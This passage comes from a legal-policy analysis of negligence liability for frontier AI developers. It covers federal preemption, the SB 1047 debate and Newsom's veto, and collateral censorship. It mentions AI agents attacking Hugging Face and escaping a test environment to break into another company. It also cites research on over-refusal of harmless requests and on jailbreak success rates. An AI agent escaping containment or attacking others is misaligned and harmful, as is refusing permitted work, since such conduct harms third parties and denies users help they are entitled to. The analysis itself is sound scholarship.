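If the developer commissioned the hacking test and the model passed, the resident could still argue that the developer should have monitored its users for signs of an attack. The test result would help the developer, especially if the testers had looked for this kind of attack. The one firm exception in Section 16 is that a defendant is not negligent for omitting a precaution that the law forbids. If a privacy statute had banned the monitoring, the resident could not base her claim on the developer's failure to do it.

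Lawmakers can change this rule by making compliance a complete defence, as Michigan did for medicines in 1995. Patients there generally could not sue a manufacturer over a drug that the Food and Drug Administration had approved, until the state repealed the defence in 2023. With a similar defence, the developer would defeat the resident's claim by producing the test certificate, even if every competitor also monitored its users.

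Such a defence gives companies certainty and may be fair when a regulator knows as much as they do. The defence is risky for frontier AI because developers usually learn about new dangers first. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may protect developers that comply, but urge caution.

### Displacing state claims

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law because the Constitution makes it supreme. Congress can preempt state law expressly, and courts also infer preemption where a state rule conflicts with a federal one, including by obstructing what Congress or an agency was trying to achieve. Most negligence claims arise under state law, so a federal AI statute could preempt them in either way.

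Two Supreme Court cases show that whether a federal rule preempts a common-law claim depends heavily on the rule's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver claimed that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. Federal rules at the time let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, because the Department of Transportation wanted a mix of devices, introduced gradually. The court held, five to four, that her claim conflicted with that plan and was therefore preempted. The federal statute had a savings clause stating that compliance did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but the majority held that the clause did not prevent ordinary conflict preemption.

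In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but a jury found its warning inadequate. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict because the approved label was only a minimum, and the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

Federal law might preempt the resident's claim if she argued that the developer should have done both testing and monitoring when a federal agency had deliberately let developers choose between them. As in *Geier*, the developer could argue that a jury must not take away a choice the agency meant to give. If the agency had instead required testing as a minimum and left developers free to add monitoring, her claim would resemble Levine's and should survive.

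Congress can also displace most claims and keep a few. In 2005 it barred most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over criminals' misuse of guns, with exceptions that include knowing violations of sales and marketing laws. Under a similar law for AI, the resident might be able to sue only if the developer had broken a specific rule. Negligence per se would then be her only way to sue, rather than an easier way to prove negligence.

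### The clauses compared

The FRONTIER Act began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. They have changed their approach to state law twice since then.

| Text | Effect on other state legislation | Effect on state negligence claims |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | None | Kept |
| AI LEAD Act | Displaced where it conflicts, but stronger protections allowed | Kept unless they conflict |
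| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development displaced for three years | Kept by name |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports displaced | Probably kept, as generally applicable law |
| FRONTIER Act revision, November 2026 | Only less protective laws displaced | Probably kept |
| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Enforcement of laws on certain risks blocked | Unknown |

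SB 1047 had the clearest clause on its relationship to existing law. The clause added the bill's duties to those under other law, relieved nobody of an existing duty and preserved existing rights and remedies. A claimant could have brought a negligence claim as before. Complying with the bill would not have given developers a defence, though they could have used it as evidence of care, as is usual in negligence cases.

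#### The AI LEAD Act

Section 304 of the U.S. Senate bill would supersede state law "only where State law conflicts" with it. States could enact or enforce stronger protections that "align with the principles of harm prevention, accountability, and transparency". The section does not mention common-law claims. However, the bill's ban on unfair contract terms covers limits on liability under "applicable State law", so its sponsors evidently expected state claims to continue.

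Parties could still dispute what counts as a conflict. The bill usually requires a plaintiff who claims careless design to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. If a state court adopted Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, a plaintiff could reach a jury without that proof. A developer might argue that this undermines the bill, whose findings list unpredictable liability as a problem. The plaintiff could answer that the malfunction rule is simply a stronger protection, and the wording of section 304 favours her.

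The café owner would gain the most from this bill because it covers financial injury and lets individuals sue. She probably has no claim under current law, and the bill would give her a federal one.

#### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The June draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate model development. It expressly preserved common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers still signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze, warning that the technology industry would use the freeze in court against state measures. The sponsors then narrowed the provision to the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses, according to a press release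 from Trahan's office.

Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says the laws it would preserve include generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, and protections for minors. Negligence law is generally applicable, so the resident's claim should survive.

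Unlike the June document, the summary does not mention common-law claims by name. A developer could therefore argue that a jury which faults it for not hiring outside testers is imposing a "substantive obligation" about auditing. It could cite *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that a ban on certain state "requirements" for medical devices also covered duties under negligence law. The exception for generally applicable laws is a good answer to this argument. *Geier* shows that a savings clause does not always preserve state claims, but nothing in the summary suggests that Congress would want developers to do only the minimum. Restoring the June language would remove most of the doubt.

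A new state statute like SB 1047 would be harder to classify. Its safety protocols, audits and incident reports would clearly fall within the three areas, but its duty to take reasonable care would not, so a state might be able to enact the duty alone. That would be odd, because the duty is the more demanding part. Such a statute also could not rely on the exception for generally applicable laws, because it would apply only to frontier developers.

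On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would create "floor preemption". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

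A federal floor would suit a duty of care much better, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires reasonable care but not audits, while the federal law requires audits but not reasonable care. If a court compared the laws provision by provision, the state duty would survive and the federal audits would still apply, but if it compared them as wholes, the state duty might be lost. The final bill should specify that courts compare the laws provision by provision.

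Industry groups would lose the single set of rules they want. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, as saying that the real question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state laws and leave any direct conflicts with state law to ordinary conflict preemption. His approach would probably produce fewer differences between states than it first appears to, because states have less reason to legislate when the federal standard is strong. Neither his approach nor the July bill would make negligence law uniform.

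#### The Senate negotiations

The bill that senators negotiated in September could have the most serious effect on negligence claims. Reuters reported that it would block states from enforcing their own laws on risks such as AI-designed biological weapons, but did not report whether a victim's lawsuit would count as state enforcement. If a lawsuit did count, and the bill gave victims no federal right to sue, people injured by such a weapon might have no claim against even a plainly careless developer, leaving them worse off than they would be without the new federal duty of care.

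#### Preemption without Congress

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state laws without a statute. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under the statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal scheme. Butler's group replied that the commission has no such authority. *Wyeth* supports that position, since the court gave no weight to an FDA statement that its labelling rules preempted state lawsuits. A regulation that Congress had authorised could preempt such lawsuits, as one did in *Geier*.

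### Whether a statute would only restate the law

If developers already owe a duty of reasonable care, a statute that only restates that duty would add little to the resident's lawsuit. She would still have to prove a breach of the same standard to the same kind of jury, and negligence per se would not help her.

A statutory duty could add to negligence law in cases where courts disagree over whether a duty exists. A duty not to "materially enable" a cyberattack, in SB 1047's phrase, plainly covers misuse by criminals. In a state whose judges would otherwise refuse claims over such misuse, a resident could gain a great deal if the statute let her sue or the judges recognized the same duty in negligence cases. The café owner would gain only if lawmakers also covered her financial loss, which the bills about catastrophes do not do. A public official could also act against the developer under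 the statute before anyone drank the water, whereas a negligence claim requires an injury.

### Whether a statute would freeze or narrow the law

The opposite worry, that a statute would stop negligence law from developing, is justified only if the statute displaces the common law or judges treat it as a complete statement of reasonable care. The worry arises because common-law judges can adapt the standard of care to each new case, while a legislature may not return to a subject for years. Traffic codes have existed for more than a century, yet juries still decide whether drivers took reasonable care.

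Judges might read a threshold in the statute as ruling out a negligence duty below it. If the statutory duty began at $500 million of damage, a developer could argue that lawmakers must have wanted no duty for smaller harms. A savings clause like SB 1047's answers that argument. Without one, the argument could at least persuade a judge who already had doubts about extending liability.

If the AI LEAD Act became law, it could slow the development of state negligence law over time, even if state claims survived. Many plaintiffs would probably prefer the Act's broader federal claim, so state courts would hear fewer cases in which to work out what negligence law requires. Federal courts would be interpreting a definition of design written in 2025. The loss might be modest, since few AI cases reach judgment anyway, and plaintiffs would be choosing the federal claim because it was better for them.

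Preemption is a much greater danger than codification. In the early twentieth century, states took away most employees' right to sue their employers for negligence, but in return they gave injured workers compensation without requiring them to prove fault. The Senate plan, as reported, would take away states' power over the worst risks, and nobody has described any compensation for victims in exchange.

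## Industry objections and the veto of SB 1047

The companies, investors and researchers who fought over SB 1047 in 2024 raised most of the objections that a duty of care still faces. In several letters, they criticized wording that the legislature removed that August, so the date of each letter matters.

### Opponents and supporters

According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, cautiously supported it. Other opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, many trade associations, and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. Some California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, urged Newsom to veto it.

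Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported SB 1047. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also supported it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), so many of them disagreed with their own companies.

Some participants had interests at stake. Andreessen Horowitz had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, and Fortune (2024) reports that Li's start-up had raised $230 million. On the other side, Wiener's office helped arrange an article by Bengio in Fortune.

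In July, Anthropic had asked for the bill to drop most enforcement before harm occurred. On August 21, it told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had wanted, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The company welcomed a clearer standard of care, under which developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse and their liability would depend partly on the quality of their safety protocols. But it found the term "reasonable care" ambiguous and worried that auditors would have to judge compliance with it.

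### Whether "reasonable care" is too vague

The vagueness objection has three steps:

- A company can plan to obey a law only if it knows what the law requires.
- Nobody has agreed on how to test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.
- Developers would therefore have to guess, and would hold back useful models to be safe.

The second step was largely true in 2024. In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade groups, wanted the federal AI Safety Institute to develop the missing standards first. Supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that NIST, the institute's parent agency, had published detailed guidance in July.

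The third step is weaker. Reasonable care depends on the methods available, so a developer without an agreed test has to do what a careful developer would do without one. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked whether it could ever be reasonable to go ahead with a model if the developer cannot rule out that someone will someday use it to cause critical harm. It could, because the bill prohibited unreasonable risk, not all risk. But the objection holds for the hardest decisions, where experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten and a developer cannot know how a court would rule.

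Some other complaints about vagueness were soon out of date. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote on August 2 that the bill barely explained "reasonable assurance". Two weeks later the legislature replaced that term with "reasonable care", which judges have interpreted for well over a century. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The draft's criminal penalties were for perjury, meaning deliberate lies to the state, and the August amendments removed them. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on August 19 that the changes added flexibility and clarity, though they still saw substantial problems.

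### Whether the law should regulate uses instead

The Chamber compared a model to an engine and imagined a law that required engine designers to guarantee that nobody could build an unreasonably dangerous car with their engine, and made them automatically liable for any harm. It argued that the maker of a general-purpose technology cannot foresee all its uses, and that the person who chooses a harmful use is to blame. Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

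The final bill neither required developers to guarantee safety nor made them automatically liable for harm. Li (2024) objected in Fortune that developers cannot predict every possible use of a model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that they would not have to, since the bill required only reasonable safeguards against a short list of severe harms.

The comparison with engines also overlooks that a developer can train a model to refuse some requests, watch for suspicious users and cut them off, while an engine maker has no way to design an engine that won't work in a getaway car. Criminal law is a poor substitute for a developer's duty of care when the attacker expects to die or cannot be found. It helps even less when no person chose the harmful use, as with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

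The Chamber gave a better example, in which a third party fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer had left out of training. Under SB 1047, the original developer would often have remained responsible for the modified version, but leaving out the data would have been good evidence that it had taken care.

### Whether a duty would end open-weight release

Meta, whose open-weight Llama models had more than 300 million downloads, argued that developers would stop publishing weights if they feared being held responsible for every use of their models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the bill would gradually phase out open source by law.

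Li was more worried about the shutdown requirement. She thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might later delete. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, answered that the requirement applied only to models under the developer's control, an exception written for open-weight developers, and this is true of the final bill.

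Bengio has long supported open source but does not think it is always good. He cites an open model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse images on a massive scale. This violated the developer's terms of use, but nobody could undo it. He wants a democratic process to weigh the benefits of publication against the risks, so that the decision does not fall to the most reckless company.

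He also concedes that compliance would be more than a formality for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. This part of the objection is correct. The duty would not have restricted most open models, but it could have stopped a company from publishing a model that could help kill thousands of people once someone had trained out its safeguards. Opponents saw this as a drawback of the bill, but preventing such releases was one of its supporters' main aims.

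### Whether start-ups would suffer and companies would leave

Andreessen Horowitz claimed that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Figures from NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade association, suggest that this is rare. More than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each, which is not enough to train one covered model. A few very large companies account for much of the total, so most start-ups had raised even less.

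Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that a small company that had built its product on a covered model would lose access to the model if a court ordered a shutdown. Imbue, which thought it might train covered models in future, backed the bill anyway. In a letter quoted in *Support for SB 1047*, it described itself as proof that developers can have robust safety practices and stay competitive.

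Google predicted that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. OpenAI expected engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the law would apply to any developer doing business in the state. It added that no large company would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety tests.

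Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about the bill's reach. It noted that the text required no connection with California, and it expected courts to assume that a state law applies only within the state. Courts would probably still have applied the bill to models offered to Californians, so to avoid it a developer would have had to withdraw its product from the state as well as move its offices. The firm had an example of companies withholding products in Apple and Meta, which had announced that they would not offer some AI models in the European Union because of its regulations, although Apple's complaint concerned a law on the market power of large technology companies.

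### Whether safety of national scope belongs to Congress

OpenAI (2024) based its opposition almost entirely on who should regulate. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that the federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. It also argued that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. Its letter does not mention the duty of care. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state enforcement of the safety rules but not to their requirements.

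Many supporters would also have preferred a federal law. Bengio and colleagues wrote that Congress was gridlocked, and Anthropic doubted it would act in time. Anthropic added that California could draw on federal expertise by using NIST's guidance.

Andreessen Horowitz objected to SB 1047 on constitutional grounds. States may not burden interstate commerce far more than they benefit their own residents, and the firm called the benefit to Californians "essentially nil". That claim assumes the bill would not have prevented any disasters. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

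### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. Most of his veto message concerns which models the bill covered, and it does not mention reasonable care, unreasonable risk or liability.

Governor Gavin Newsom argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a reason to extend the duty of care to more developers.

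Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection comes closer to criticising the duty, because it concerns how much the law demands. But the model that summarises emails for one customer may be the same model that could help another make a pathogen. Newsom's criteria suit software that screens job applicants or hospital patients. They would not cover a terrorist at home asking a chatbot for help, because that involves no critical decision or sensitive data.

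Newsom's demand for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI could be an argument against any duty enacted before that evidence is available. However, what counts as reasonable care changes with the evidence, and Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes a warning that acting on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

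The Office of Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted a law that sorts models by danger instead of size, though he did not explain how to measure a model's danger before anyone has built it.

In his veto message, Newsom rejected some of the industry's arguments. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he thought California might have to act alone if Congress did not. The message is therefore weak authority against a duty of care. It may not contain all his reasons, though. He noted early in it that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had warned in the spring against over-regulating them.

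Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law kept a compute threshold, the feature he had criticised most in his veto message, but left out the duty of care, which he had not mentioned there.

### The predictions compared with events

| Prediction in 2024 | Who made it | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models may become as dangerous as the largest | Newsom | Partly confirmed for capabilities, with no catastrophe to test it |
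| SB 1047 would drive companies or talent out of California | OpenAI, trade groups | Untested, but OpenAI and Anthropic stayed under SB 53 |
| If the bill passed, foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year | Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor | Chinese models took the lead without the bill |
| Federal rules would do the job better | OpenAI | No federal law |
| Serious misuse might come in as little as one to three years | Anthropic | Serious hacking, but no mass casualties |
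| Removing the bill's basic measures would look like a mistake within a year | Bengio and colleagues | Companies reported more dangerous capabilities, but no catastrophe followed |

Newsom's prediction has done fairly well, at least for mathematics, where small distilled models can now match much larger ones.

SB 53 is a weak test of whether companies would leave California, because it requires much less than SB 1047 did. Senator Scott Wiener's office says SB 53 put into law safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. Companies had little reason to leave over rules they said they were already following. California's 2018 privacy law is a better precedent for Wiener's case, because it imposed new obligations on technology companies. He recalls that opponents also predicted an exodus then, and that it did not happen.

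In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI denied this and argued that the framework required them only in narrower circumstances. Because SB 53 imposes no duty of care, the dispute was about what the framework meant rather than whether it was reasonable to release the model without those safeguards.

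Stoica's prediction depended on the bill becoming law, but Newsom vetoed it. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open-weight models had still overtaken Meta's by 2025, so American leadership in open models was less secure than Stoica had assumed. The bill might still have widened the gap.

Of the industry's objections, the argument for waiting for federal action has held up worst. In its letter, OpenAI relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and on bills such as the Future of AI Innovation Act, which never passed. Wiener had warned before the veto that Republicans planned to repeal the order. Two years after the veto, Congress still has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

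The supporters' warnings have not fully come true either. NetChoice (2024), a trade group, called the harms the bill targeted theoretical because nobody had used a model to cause mass casualties. Nobody has done so since. But NetChoice also relied on a study concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot acquire new skills on their own. That conclusion looks much less reassuring after hundreds of agents taught themselves a way out of a test environment and broke into another company.

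### Developers' positions by late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported. It had also supported federal regulation in 2024, but the measures it praised then were mostly voluntary commitments and support for research. Its blueprint would base the federal rules on existing state laws, none of which appears to impose a general duty of care.

Anthropic's position has changed less obviously. In its August 2024 letter, it warned that a law requiring only transparency would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, and suggested greater liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules. News accounts of its 2026 draft bill do not mention liability or a duty of care.

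No major developer appears to have endorsed a general statutory duty of care on its own merits. Anthropic came closest in 2024, when it welcomed SB 1047's standard of care as part of a bill it thought was probably worthwhile. Musk also backed the bill, but that is weak evidence of his view of this one clause. Google and Meta opposed the bill, and neither appears to have accepted such a duty since.

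The companies have not accepted a statute that would let the government enforce the duty of care they already owe. They have a practical reason to prefer testing, disclosure and audit. They can finish a test or publish a report and know that they have complied, whereas a duty of care lets a court decide later that they should have done more. The obligations they accept are also close to what the leading laboratories already do, so the main burden falls on competitors that do less.

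### The White House's position

The Trump administration has opposed new state and federal mandates on developers. Besides setting up its task force to challenge state AI laws, it published recommendations in March 2026 asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when somebody else uses a model to break the law. The second request directly opposes SB 1047's approach, since most of the harms the bill addressed involve a criminal misusing somebody else's model. The White House also did not want Congress to create a new AI regulator.

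On September 14, Trump said that existing law was adequate. Republican senators were negotiating a duty of care at the time, and OpenAI, the largest developer in the country, had asked for mandatory rules only days earlier.

The administration does intervene when it sees a danger, and it had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models that June. Such an order can stop a particular model, but it gives other developers no guidance on what precautions to take. Under a duty of care, Anthropic could have argued in court that its precautions were reasonable, and its competitors could have learned from the ruling.

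## Civil-liberties objections and collateral censorship

The companies that fought SB 1047 complained mainly about cost and uncertainty. Civil-liberties groups worry more about the people who use AI models. A developer that fears liability may train its model to refuse lawful questions. Those users can't challenge the refusal as a violation of free speech, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies.

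Governments traditionally controlled speech by punishing speakers and publishers. Balkin (2014), in *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation*, explains that governments can also threaten internet intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's words, to make them block speech. Lawyers call this collateral censorship.

Any liability for speech makes speakers cautious. In *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, Wu (2011) argues that intermediaries pose a special problem because they are more cautious than the speakers. Suppose an employee posts a true allegation of fraud on a financial message board. She wants to expose the fraud and has seen the documents. The board's operator gains almost nothing from her post and can't check it, so if both could be sued, she might take the risk while the operator deletes the post.

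The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Smith v. California* (1959). A local ordinance made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. The court struck it down, reasoning that sellers would stock only books they had inspected, which would limit what the public could buy.

Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. The developer pays when somebody uses its model to cause harm.
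2. It receives only a small part of the value of lawful answers.
3. It cannot cheaply tell dangerous requests from lawful ones.
4. It will therefore refuse many lawful requests.
5. The state will thereby have suppressed speech that it could not ban directly.

### When refusing pays

Suppose a developer earns one cent from answering a certain kind of chemistry question, and each answer is worth $1 to the person who asked. One question in 10 million comes from a criminal who will use the answer to do $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is 10 cents per answer. Society gains from answering, but a developer that had to pay for all the damage would refuse, because it would earn one cent per answer and expect to pay ten.

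That is the result under strict liability. Under a duty of reasonable care, the developer should owe nothing, because the loss to lawful users counts in the Hand test as part of the burden of refusing. The fourth step then depends on courts making mistakes. If the developer expects a jury to wrongly find it careless in more than 10% of such cases, answering costs more than the cent it earns. Legal fees would lower that threshold, since even a hopeless lawsuit is expensive to defend against.

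The second step is weaker for AI than for a message board. Wu points out that advertising revenue barely depends on any single post, so deleting one costs the operator almost nothing. A chatbot user notices a refusal immediately, is often a paying customer and can switch to a competitor.

### Three requests

Suppose a virology student asks a model how a mutation helps a flu virus attach to human cells. Textbooks answer this, and both SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act exclude harm from public information, so the developer would risk little if the model answered. A doctoral student's question is a harder case, because a terrorist might type the same words. Refusing some lawful questions like this may be reasonable when a mistake could kill thousands of people. The fifth step is partly right here. Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only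 if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student intends this. A duty of care would also cover a developer that was careless but had no such intent or knowledge.

A security researcher asks for working code that exploits a known flaw, to test a client's network. The third step is most convincing here, since an attacker needs the same code and nothing in the request proves who owns the network. A refusal could also make the client less safe. The developer could check researchers' identities and give them a less restricted model, but this would shut out amateurs and people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

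When a user tells a chatbot that he is thinking about killing himself, the catastrophe bills do not apply, but a broader duty might. Refusing to talk could itself be careless under that duty, so the company would be more likely to have the chatbot give him a crisis number and end the conversation. That would help some people and drive others away. The fifth step is most convincing here, because the government would be pressing a company to remove words that it can't punish a person for saying. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the parts of a criminal law that prohibited advising or encouraging suicide, though it upheld the ban on assisting it.

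### Evidence from copyright law and FOSTA

Under American copyright law, a website can generally avoid liability for what its users post if it promptly removes material after a complaint. The R Street Institute objects that a mere accusation is enough to get lawful speech removed. Wu cites a 2006 study by Urban and Quilter in which more than 30% of complaints raised substantive legal questions about the copyright claim. A larger 2016 study by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield sampled about 1,800 complaints from an archive of more than 100 million and found clear reasons to doubt roughly 28% of the sample.

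Those studies measured how many complaints were doubtful, not how many lawful pages were removed. In 2004 a Dutch group, Bits of Freedom, tested removal directly by posting an 1871 text, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then complaining about it from a free email account. Seven providers took the text down. But under copyright law, a company can normally end its liability by removing the material. A duty of care would work differently, because refusing one question would not protect a developer that had tested its model carelessly.

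The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2018, known as FOSTA, made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also removed some of websites' immunity from lawsuits over sex trafficking. Within days of the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its personal-ads section, including ads from people looking for a date. The Government Accountability Office found that federal prosecutors had used the new offence only once by March 2021, so the threat of liability changed companies' behaviour far more than actual cases did.

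FOSTA's effects on people are harder to measure. In a 2020 survey by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, about 72% of 98 people who worked online said the law had made their income less stable. The respondents were not a random sample, and their incomes may also have been affected by the government's seizure of Backpage, a major advertising site, days before the president signed the law. FOSTA also exposed website owners to prison, which is much more frightening than a negligence suit.

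### Evidence from AI models

Researchers have measured over-refusal, a model's refusal of harmless requests. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused only about 6%, yet it also refused nearly all the dangerous prompts in the test. A larger benchmark, OR-Bench (2024), found a rank correlation of almost 0.9 between models' refusal rates for toxic prompts and for harmless ones. Safer models therefore usually over-refused more, though GPT-4's results suggest that a model can be safe with much less over-refusal than Llama 2 showed.

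Anthropic reported in 2025 that filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut the success rate of synthetic attempts to bypass its safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. These are the company's own figures, and most ordinary requests have nothing to do with biology, so a virologist could be refused much more often than the average user. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt the third step for a duty limited to such weapons.

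None of this research tests the effects of a duty of care for AI developers. The models refused harmless requests even without such a duty, mostly because their developers feared misuse and bad publicity. A statute could increase these refusals, but the studies can't show by how much.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Before the AI bills, civil-liberties groups made this argument against the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed that bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it. It would have required online platforms to take reasonable care in their design features to prevent listed harms to minors, including depression, eating disorders and suicidal behaviour.

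The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the bill. They argued that a platform can't know which post will depress a particular teenager, so it would hide whole subjects, such as recovery from an eating disorder or gender identity. Supporters answered that the duty concerned design, not content, and that the bill did not require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for material. The sponsors also removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty, after which several LGBTQ organisations, but not EFF, dropped their opposition.

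Both sides were right, but about different features. A duty to limit notifications hardly affects speech, because a notification at 2 a.m. can keep a teenager awake whatever it says. A recommendation system does harm mainly through the content it recommends, so a company required to make its recommendations safe has to judge that content.

Nonnecke cites the Kids Online Safety Act as a precedent for a chatbot duty of care, but the two cases differ. An exemption for material that a minor asks for would cover almost everything a chatbot says, since it mostly answers requests. But a chatbot also composes its own answers, so its developer can't as easily claim that the speech is somebody else's.

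### What the groups have said about AI bills

EFF, the ACLU and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) appear to have said little about the duties of care in SB 1047, the AI LEAD Act and Senator Blackburn's draft. They have objected much more clearly to related measures.

All three joined the coalition letter in TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User-Generated Content at Risk*. The letter opposed Hawley's bill to strip generative AI of Section 230 immunity, calling it a threat to free expression and content moderation.

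FIRE criticised Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, an early version of which would have required developers of certain systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. FIRE objected to "preemptively saddling developers with broad liability for an AI model's possible output" and wanted victims to use existing law against the people who misuse AI. The same objection would apply to most of SB 1047's duty, but existing law is a weak remedy when the person who misused the model is dead or anonymous.

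More recently, the groups have focused on age checks. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. EFF warns that the bill could force companies to collect sensitive identity data and could cover even customer-service bots. In *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody*, Coleman (2026), FIRE's legislative counsel, sees many of the same threats in the CHATBOT Act and argues that governments should target illegal conduct without burdening the exchange of ideas.

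These objections apply to parts of Blackburn's draft. Barnes & Thornburg reports that the draft would require age verification for all chatbot users and ban minors from AI companions. It would also require yearly audits of high-risk systems for viewpoint discrimination, which could give auditors influence over a model's output on politics. None of these provisions is a duty of care, but the chatbot duty would have a similar effect to the age-verification requirement if companies decided they needed to know each user's age to comply.

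The AI LEAD Act divides groups that work on technology and civil rights. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) endorsed it because liability would encourage companies to consider safety when designing products. The privacy group EPIC has promoted a model bill that would also treat chatbots as products. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) criticised the Act and highlighted its broad definition of harm.

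According to the findings in the U.S. Senate text, the AI LEAD Act sets rules for product liability "without implicating expressive speech", but no operative section puts that limit into effect. The Act covers reputational injury and emotional distress, which a chatbot usually causes with words. It would also allow strict liability for reputational injury, although the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose defamation liability without fault. A court would probably refuse to apply strict liability to a false statement about a matter of public concern.

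### Whether a model's output is speech

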